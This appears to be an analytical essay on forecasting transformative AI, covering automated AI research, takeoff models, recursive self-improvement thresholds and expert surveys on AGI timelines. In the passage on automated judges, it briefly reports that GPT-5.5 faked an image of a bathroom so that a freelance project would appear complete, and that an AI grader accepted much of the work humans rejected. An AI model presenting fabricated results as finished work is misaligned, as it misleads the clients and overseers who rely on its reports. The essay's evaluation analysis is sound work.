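The agent also has to recognise its errors. If it attempts the 20-step job five times, and the attempts are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one is correct. But if it can't tell which attempts are correct and picks one at random, its chance of success is 36%, the same as with one attempt. Programmers can often write a test that fails when the code is wrong, but there is no such test for whether an advertisement would satisfy a tree-care company.

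The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automated judge for its projects. It adjusted the judge until its verdicts on older models matched the human evaluators' pass rate of 3.3%, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work the judge accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its 3D model was a malformed lump. To detect this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software, and using such software is one of the things agents do worst.

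People can check the work instead, which makes an unreliable agent useful well before it can replace anyone. Suppose a freelancer gives every project to an agent first, spends an hour reviewing the result, and does the whole project herself if the result isn't good enough. If a project would take her 11.5 hours, an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time cuts her average to just under eight hours. With the 2025 agent, which succeeded 2.5% of the time, she would have averaged over twelve hours, more than if she had done every project herself.

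## Automating research: the strongest case for a text threshold

An AI agent that fails most freelance projects could still change the world if it were good enough at research. Scientists spend much of their time reading, writing and programming, and a text-based AGI could by definition do all of that. The technology it helped develop could then change other kinds of work, including physical jobs that a language model can't do, because it could help design robots to do them. This argument, the strongest for the sufficiency claim, depends on how much research can be done on a computer and whether faster research makes further research faster still.

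### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky named this target PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. As with "transformative AI", Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid assuming that only AGI could change the world so much. An AI system could automate research without being able to do unrelated jobs, such as running a restaurant.

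To show how developers might train one, he imagined a game whose moves include downloading papers, designing experiments and planning manufacturing processes, while human judges rate how fast science advances. He thought this would be wildly impractical and expected PASTA to emerge from separate systems instead. One system could learn to judge whether a paper is original and another to find its errors, and developers could use both to train a third to write papers that are original and correct. Companies would build many such systems for their own purposes until together they could do research without human scientists.

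Karnofsky expected explosive progress because the number of human minds currently limits innovation, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas. He thought this could happen even if they were only as good as people at that work, because they could copy themselves.

The definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much faster science has to become. It also covers more than text. Every move in Karnofsky's game takes place on a computer, but biology also requires physical work, such as feeding lab mice, so a text-based AGI wouldn't be PASTA by itself.

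AI research requires little physical work because its experiments are computer programs, so a text-based AGI with enough chips could do nearly all of it. Forecasters have therefore concentrated on AI research, in the hope that better AI would then take on chip design, chemistry and robotics.

### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and defined a cognitive task as anything that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, which includes parts of a plumber's job. He counted a task as one AI could automate only if automating it would be profitable and firms could make the necessary changes within a year.

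Like Cotra, Davidson measured the gap in effective compute. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, the 20% mark would take 10^32 FLOP and full automation would take 10^36, a gap of 10,000 times. The evidence for this estimate was weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough to close the gap, which would make it about 100,000 times. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggested a gap of only about 100 times. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

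If AI gave no help with research, the crossing would take about eight years by a simple calculation and 12 in a more detailed simulation. Adding the effect of automation cut the 12 years to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs. The median crossing time fell to about three years, but it was under ten months in a tenth of the runs and over 12 years in another tenth.

Automation speeds up research in two ways in his model. If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, which helps until the remaining human tasks hold everything up. When AI does a share x of the tasks, the speed-up lies between these limits:

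1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

When AI does 50% of the work, the speed-up is 2 to 8 times; at 75% it is 4 to 64 times, and at 90% it is 10 to 1,000 times. Each upper figure is the cube of the lower one, and the exponent of three comes from Davidson's guess about how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. Most of the acceleration comes near full automation, so a modest effect when AI does a quarter of the work is no evidence that the effect will stay modest.

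Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors date for the same compute requirement. The gap was partly due to automation and partly due to his assumption that spending would grow faster. Like the Direct Approach, his model leaves out deployment delays.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, starts from a narrower event, which was originally the arrival of the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required that a company be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The group now uses a lower bar, the *automated coder*. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this bar is met when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.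 The engineers might still be very useful at that point, because AI only has to be worth more than they are.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines four later milestones.

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the whole coding staff of an AI project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the best human researcher's judgement, so that the project needs no human researchers |
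| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the model treats as automating 95% of US remote jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

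The second milestone requires *research taste*, the group's term for the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Taste matters more once coding is automated, because a project that can write any experiment in minutes still has enough chips to run only some of them.

TED-AI is close to the remote worker that Cotra had in mind. Using the automated coder to forecast when transformative AI will arrive therefore depends heavily on the step from an AI that does AI research to one that does most remote jobs. The AI Futures Project calls its translation between these two kinds of ability very rough.

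The group originally forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this because a single parameter, which governs whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged similar weaknesses and added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, the group's favourite method, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

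Kokotajlo's median estimates for a simple version are that AI now multiplies these engineers' speed by 2, that the excess of this multiplier over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028.

Measurements of the present uplift differ widely. A METR study found that AI made developers only 4% to 20% faster, though METR thought this was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about four. With the same doubling time, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 if the starting uplift is 1.04 and in autumn 2027 if it is four. The date depends surprisingly little on how useful AI is today and more on the doubling time. A doubling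 time of ten months instead of five would move Kokotajlo's own date to early 2030.

His overall median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December 2025 and the spring update. Eli Lifland's median was mid-2032 in December and moved by a similar amount. In August the group described its dates as only slightly earlier than before, and Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%. These forecasts are now conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a new law could delay the automated coder without proving the forecasts wrong.

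The group found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement seems like weaker confirmation than three independent measurements would be. The same people chose the parameters, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. All three methods also feed into the same model of how fast compute and algorithms will improve.

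### When faster research keeps getting faster

An automated coder speeds up AI research, but the gain could soon level off. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, AI has to add research capacity faster than the problems get harder.

The condition is that each doubling of research effort must yield more than a doubling of software efficiency. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the research that the same chips can do each month. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, at twice the speed, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

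b = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, b is below 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

AI 2027 used values of r from 1.56 to 2.77. At 1.56, each doubling of software efficiency takes 56% more research than the one before. But AI does research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 78% as long. If the first takes six months, the second takes under five, and ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take just over two years.

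In the newer AI Futures Model's median estimate, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. This corresponds to an r of about 0.79, which is below the threshold of 1. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take just over seven months, and the first ten would take 13 years in total.

| r | Basis | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
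|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | AI 2027, higher value | 64% | 1.4 years |
| 1.56 | AI 2027, lower value | 78% | 2.1 years |
| 1.25 | Davidson | 87% | 2.9 years |
| 1 | The dividing line | 100% | 5 years |
| 0.79 | AI Futures Model, median | 120% | 13 years |

Davidson based his figure of 1.25 on an estimate of past spending on software research that he called shaky, and he expected a shortage of compute for experiments to slow progress. The AI Futures Project is also unsure whether each doubling would take less time than the last, which happens in 38% of its simulations.

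Progress can still be rapid below the line, because companies keep buying chips. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. Acceleration above the line can also be brief. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until the other parts hold it back. If a model needs two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half.

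### How much research AI does now

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models do the rating, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise reflects generous ratings. By Davidson's formula, fully automating 26% of the tasks would make research 1.35 to 2.5 times as fast. Supervised work isn't fully automated, so the true effect is probably smaller.

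That same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. Since the agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that long, they finished fewer than one in five on their own. Such a system could save researchers a lot of time but could not replace them.

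An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A check with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the view that coding will be automated before research judgement.

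Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste. Those tasks have verifiable answers, which open-ended research often lacks.

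Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this help is enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the team set r at about 1. They also estimated that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

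They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

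Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, though the feedback is strengthening. That conclusion looks fragile because they assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research inputs, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up the experiments she is waiting for. Better data could settle much of this, but they found no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research.

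### The case for broad automation

Barnett built his Direct Approach around automating science, but he later argued against treating research as the main route to transformation. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), he and Ege Erdil argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

Part of their argument is that research accounts for less economic growth than people tend to assume. Much growth comes from investment in machines and buildings, from firms getting better with practice, and from the spread of existing methods. Ordinary labour, by contrast, is a large part of the economy. By Davidson's own figures, world output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so automating 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year before AI had discovered anything.

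Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be automated much earlier than other work. A scientist has to reason about hard problems, but also plan over months, work with colleagues, handle equipment and notice when something looks wrong. An AI that could do all of this could do many other jobs too, and companies would already be using less capable versions for them. On this view, the economy changes visibly, in offices and factories, before anyone fully automates science, so a forecaster waiting for an automated scientist would be waiting for a late event.

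A defender of the research target can reply that the value of research lies in its effect on growth. An extra $10 trillion is a 10% rise in output, or about three years of ordinary growth, whereas permanently faster technological progress could soon be worth far more. This is a good answer to a comparison of dollar values, but broad automation can compound as well. AI that does useful work earns money, which AI companies can spend on more chips and data to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models and show that it could in principle sustain an acceleration without faster research.

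The disagreement about order is harder to resolve, and the answer probably differs between sciences. The argument about the range of a scientist's work is persuasive for biologists, but AI researchers do most of their work at a computer. AI companies also have a strong incentive to automate their own work first. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. So AI research could well be automated early, even if Erdil and Barnett are right about science as a whole.

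Automating AI research might still not transform the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and more slowly at work such as management or product design. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would meet the condition for a self-sustaining loop but fall far short of a second industrial revolution.

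Kokotajlo answers that automated researchers would soon discover what current AI lacks, such as ways to keep learning on the job or to learn from less data. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that a narrow system might find such a method while trying to raise benchmark scores. That is possible, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents had trouble with this kind of open-ended work, and nobody knows whether more skill at measurable tasks will make agents better at it.

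### Experiments, chips and laboratories

Even a perfect AI researcher has to wait for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a project takes two weeks to code and two weeks to run, an AI that writes the code instantly makes the project only twice as fast. If other teams want the same chips, waiting for them may use up much of the time saved.

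Part of the reply is that researchers with better taste choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Lifland adds that companies with abundant AI labour could move towards research that needs more thinking and less compute. Both effects seem real, but nobody knows how large they are. Whitfill and Wu, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute in AI research, but reached no firm conclusion.

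Some discoveries may also be useful only to developers with bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the compute available for training. At that limit, automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but the models would stop improving until someone built more data centres. In the United States, local opposition helped cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

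Outside AI research, the delays are more physical. Chemists need reagents and robotics teams need motors, and both have to wait for things to heat up, wear out or break. In Davidson's model, some tasks likewise require equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up progress in computer hardware about 100 times but raise world output only about sixfold. That increase would be enormous, but it would happen once, and further growth would depend on how quickly people and machines could build more equipment.

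Defenders of the research target expect AI to speed up that construction too. Halstead thinks the step from an automated coder to TED-AI is quite unlikely to take more than five years once automated work on hardware is taken into account. But TED-AI is a milestone for remote work. A system that reached it could design a better robot, and the first factory to make that robot would still need land, machine tools and people to install the tools.

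## Expert surveys: every task against every occupation

The 2047 date in Growiec and Prettner's list is for an event that, unlike TED-AI, includes physical work. It comes from a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey also tests how much the definition affects the forecast, because AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two very similar questions. In 2023, the resulting dates were 69 years apart.

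### Two wordings, assigned by chance

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered $50 for taking part. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

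One group of 1,714 people forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than people. Both questions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

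Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. These dates aren't the median respondent's answers, although people often call them medians.

Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and the gap is just as obvious there, so it doesn't come from the curve-fitting.

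| What respondents estimated | Median answer for every task (HLMI) | Median answer for every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

These answers are very odd, because an occupation is made of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do all of a plumber's work, and the same goes for every other job. HLMI should therefore imply FAOL, or very nearly. The wording of FAOL also seems slightly easier to satisfy, since it requires only that the machines *could* be built. So FAOL should be at least about as likely as HLMI by any given year, yet the median respondents gave FAOL a 2% chance within twenty years and HLMI a 30% chance. Respondents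 were assigned their question at random, so a difference of opinion between the two groups is not a plausible explanation.

### Where the 69 years might come from

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who forecast FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters, but this can't explain much of the gap. For disruption alone to lower the chance from 30% to 2%, respondents would have to give science only about a 7% chance of continuing normally for the next twenty years.

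The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of a job that will be especially hard to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. The survey can't test this, because everyone who forecast FAOL answered the questions in the same order. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, which makes the surveys comparable but also repeats this flaw.

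Respondents may also think of a job as more than its tasks. Based on testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that people might picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated give little support to this idea. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 responses, so AI researchers seem to expect work like their own to be automated last. Science, healthcare, management and the arts came next. Surgeons and nurses work with their hands, but none of the top five categories is a manual trade.

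Respondents may also have read adoption into the question despite the instruction not to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that they may expect people to keep AI out of at least one job, which would be enough to delay FAOL indefinitely. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their review of AGI forecasting, where they write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. If people who work on forecasts professionally can miss the instruction, some respondents probably did too.

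The spread of answers fits this explanation. Adamczewski found that respondents' estimates of the chance of FAOL by 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. We would expect two clusters if some people treated FAOL as much the same thing as HLMI and others treated it as a question about what society will permit, though the clusters could also reflect a real disagreement. In either case, the 2116 date falls between the two groups and doesn't represent the view of either. The sceptical group is large enough that the averaged curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

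In all of these explanations, the FAOL date is too late, but the HLMI date may be too early. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 single tasks, and the combined forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years, compared with 24 for HLMI. A machine that can do every task can do that one, so HLMI can't come first. The three-year difference could be noise, since only about 250 people answered each task question, but "every task" should still come later than the hardest single task, probably by a good margin. Many respondents seem to have read "every" as closer to "most".

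### Asking for a year or for a probability

Within each definition, AI Impacts also tested two ways of asking the question. Half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a certain number of years. For HLMI, the respondents who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The 2047 date combines the two sets of answers with equal weight.

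The question's format also affects answers about much narrower targets. Asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. When the question was how likely machines were to have this ability by 2043, the median answer was only 50%. Grace and colleagues don't know which format gives more accurate forecasts.

Changing how respondents enter their answer can move the forecast date by 17 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. That is more than the 14 years between the 2033 and 2047 entries in Growiec and Prettner's list. But the gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger and appears in both formats, so the format can't explain it.

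Readers rarely see any of this, because reports of the survey that give a date usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked twenty works that cited the survey. Six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the other thirteen gave neither. Growiec and Prettner's list also uses only the HLMI date. With the FAOL date instead, the list would run from 2027 to 2116, and its range would grow from twenty years to 89.

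Adamczewski's remedy is to pool the answers to both questions, which gives a single date of 2073. He reasons that readers will remember only one number, so it shouldn't be one picked to suit whoever is quoting it. That is a fair worry, but the pooled date makes sense only if both groups were forecasting the same event. If some of them were forecasting what machines can do and others what society will allow, 2073 isn't a forecast of either. His other suggestion, to report a range instead of a single year, seems better. On his pooled figures, full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

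### The same questions over eight years

AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers in December 2024 and published them in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), the forecast date has moved to 2042 for HLMI and to 2098 for FAOL.

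| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but changes in it may not mean much because only 97 people forecast FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Still, it has never been less than 50 years.

The biggest change in the HLMI date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved 13 years earlier after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have concluded that AI was becoming more general without expecting any particular ability much sooner. Or they may have based their HLMI forecasts on a general impression of how fast the field was moving, which had just changed a great deal.

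The 2042 date was already old when it was published, since respondents answered eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Only 10% of the people invited replied, down from 15% the year before. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Correcting for another known bias would also move the date earlier. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, and AI Impacts found that they were less likely to reply.

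None of these long-range forecasts can be checked yet, so nobody knows how accurate they are. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that answers which change so much with the wording can't be an accurate guide. But surveys have one advantage over the other methods, because random assignment lets them measure how much a change of definition moves a forecast while everything else about the forecasters stays the same.

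### Half of all tasks, or nearly all of them

An earlier survey used a lower threshold. Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee conducted it at three AI conferences in 2018 and described it in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which is separate from Karnofsky's series of the same name. They defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. This definition is closer to Karnofsky's jobs route than to his comparison with the industrial revolution.

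The questionnaire didn't use the term or "AGI". Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. They answered first for any collection of separate systems and then, at the higher shares, for a single "broadly capable" system. There were 164 complete responses, and the table gives the median estimate of how long until there is a 50% chance that AI can do each share.

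| Share of paid tasks | Any collection of AI systems | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (about 2050) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

Requiring one system to do everything made surprisingly little difference, adding seven and a half years at 90% of tasks and nothing at 99%. Raising the share from half of tasks to nearly all of them added forty years. On this evidence, a forecast depends much less on whether AGI must be a single system than on how many of the hardest tasks the definition includes.

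The table also bears on the necessity claim, that nothing short of AGI would be transformative. By Gruetzemacher's definition, these researchers expected AI to be capable of transforming society in 2028, and they didn't expect anything close to AGI until 2068. But the definition refers to replacing people, while respondents judged only what would be feasible. They also weren't asked whether automating half of all tasks would transform society.

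"Feasible" is also a loose standard. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018. Davidson thought the models of the time were far from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, but much of the difference must come from his stricter test, which also required automation to be profitable and quick.

The survey also helps a little to explain the 69-year gap. Its respondents expected AI to be able to do 99% of paid tasks in 2068. That is close to the 2061 date for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and seventy years before that survey's date for FAOL. So AI researchers at the time don't seem to have thought that most paid work would take a century to automate. The late FAOL dates came from questions about occupations that made no allowance for the last 1%.

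### The ninetieth percentile, without the physical jobs

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament that Hadshar used, now has a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. It asks them for specific, measurable predictions and later scores their accuracy, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. AI Impacts doesn't follow up with its respondents in this way, although no one will be able to score a forecast about AGI in 2050 for decades.

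The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, well after the Metaculus crowd's dates in the early 2030s.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, judged by whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under this assumption gives an unconditional chance of about 40%, so the date with even odds is later than 2050. Multiplying medians is a rough method, but comparing 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042 requires some adjustment, because AI Impacts' averages already include the people who think HLMI may never come.

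This comparison also produces a reversal, because HLMI is the harder target but has the earlier date. A machine that does every task better than human workers would surely beat a very good accountant at accountancy, and it would also have to lay bricks. HLMI's date is earlier even though its respondents answered more than a year before the panel did. The definitions can't explain this, but the surveys also differ in who answered and in what they were asked. The panel's question is about occupations, which always produce later dates than tasks in AI Impacts' surveys.

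Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk") reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those asked, 22.3% said that such a system exists, and a further 43.7% expected one within five years. The sample is too small and its selection too unclear to support strong conclusions. Still, the view that AGI exists under this definition is compatible with another panel's forecast of 2050, because that panel used a stricter definition.

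### How soon after the machines

AI Impacts also asked what would happen once HLMI existed. Of all the questions in these surveys, this comes closest to testing the timing claim, that AGI and transformation would arrive at the same time. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance of explosive improvement in global technology within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. Respondents also rated the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought it about as likely to be right as wrong.

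Mowshowitz finds this baffling. He thinks a tenfold acceleration obviously follows if machines are better than people at everything. He has a point, because HLMI covers far more than the automated researchers whose effects Davidson and the AI Futures Project tried to model. It also covers the work of builders, electricians and the people who install machine tools. But the definition requires only that machines could do all this work, so someone would still have to make enough of them. Respondents may have had this delay in mind, but we can't tell their reasons from their answers to AI Impacts' question about speed.

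Researchers' date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but their estimates of how quickly the world would change afterwards stayed at 20% and 80% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. By these estimates, 2042 is probably too early for transformation, even if HLMI arrives when they expect.

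## The 2043 essay: nearly all human work, including physical work, at a human price

AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore adoption and consider only what machines could do. Open Philanthropy also took cost into account in its 2023 prize contest, which asked entrants how likely AGI was by 2043. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that developers could quickly and cheaply train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about the cost of a human worker or less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) put the chance at 0.4%.

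Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Both expected stunning progress in AI by 2043. Their figure is so low because they read the definition literally. "Nearly all" valuable tasks includes nursing, roofing and teaching children to swim, so language models that read and write as well as people would not count. Nor would a superhuman AGI that costs more than the people it could replace, or a cheap one that is good at some jobs and bad at others.

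They called the remaining target "transformative AGI". It demands more than a large economic effect, and Sanders said in discussion that they would have given a higher probability to AI that more than doubled world output.

### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the forecast into ten steps. Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
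|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
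| Wars don't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The arithmetic is right. The essay includes a step about learning because of the 2043 deadline. If someone builds the first AGI in 2038, it has only a few years to learn nearly every job, so it must learn each one faster than a person would. It is less obvious how AI itself might cause a delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined an expensive superintelligence warning people to slow down.

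The last five figures are the chances that wars, pandemics and so on won't push transformative AGI past the deadline, not the chances that they won't happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, for example, and the chance that war would push transformative AGI past the deadline at 30%. Their overall estimate depends heavily on the deadline. They gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053.

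### How much of the pessimism comes from the definition

A text-based AGI doesn't need a body, so the estimate can leave out the robot step. That raises it from 0.40% to only 0.67%. But whether three other steps are needed also depends on the definition of AGI. A system that cost $1,000 an hour to run would still count as a text-based AGI, and it could exist without enough chips to replace the world's workforce. It probably doesn't need the learning step either, since the main argument for that step concerns skills that AI has to practise in the real world.

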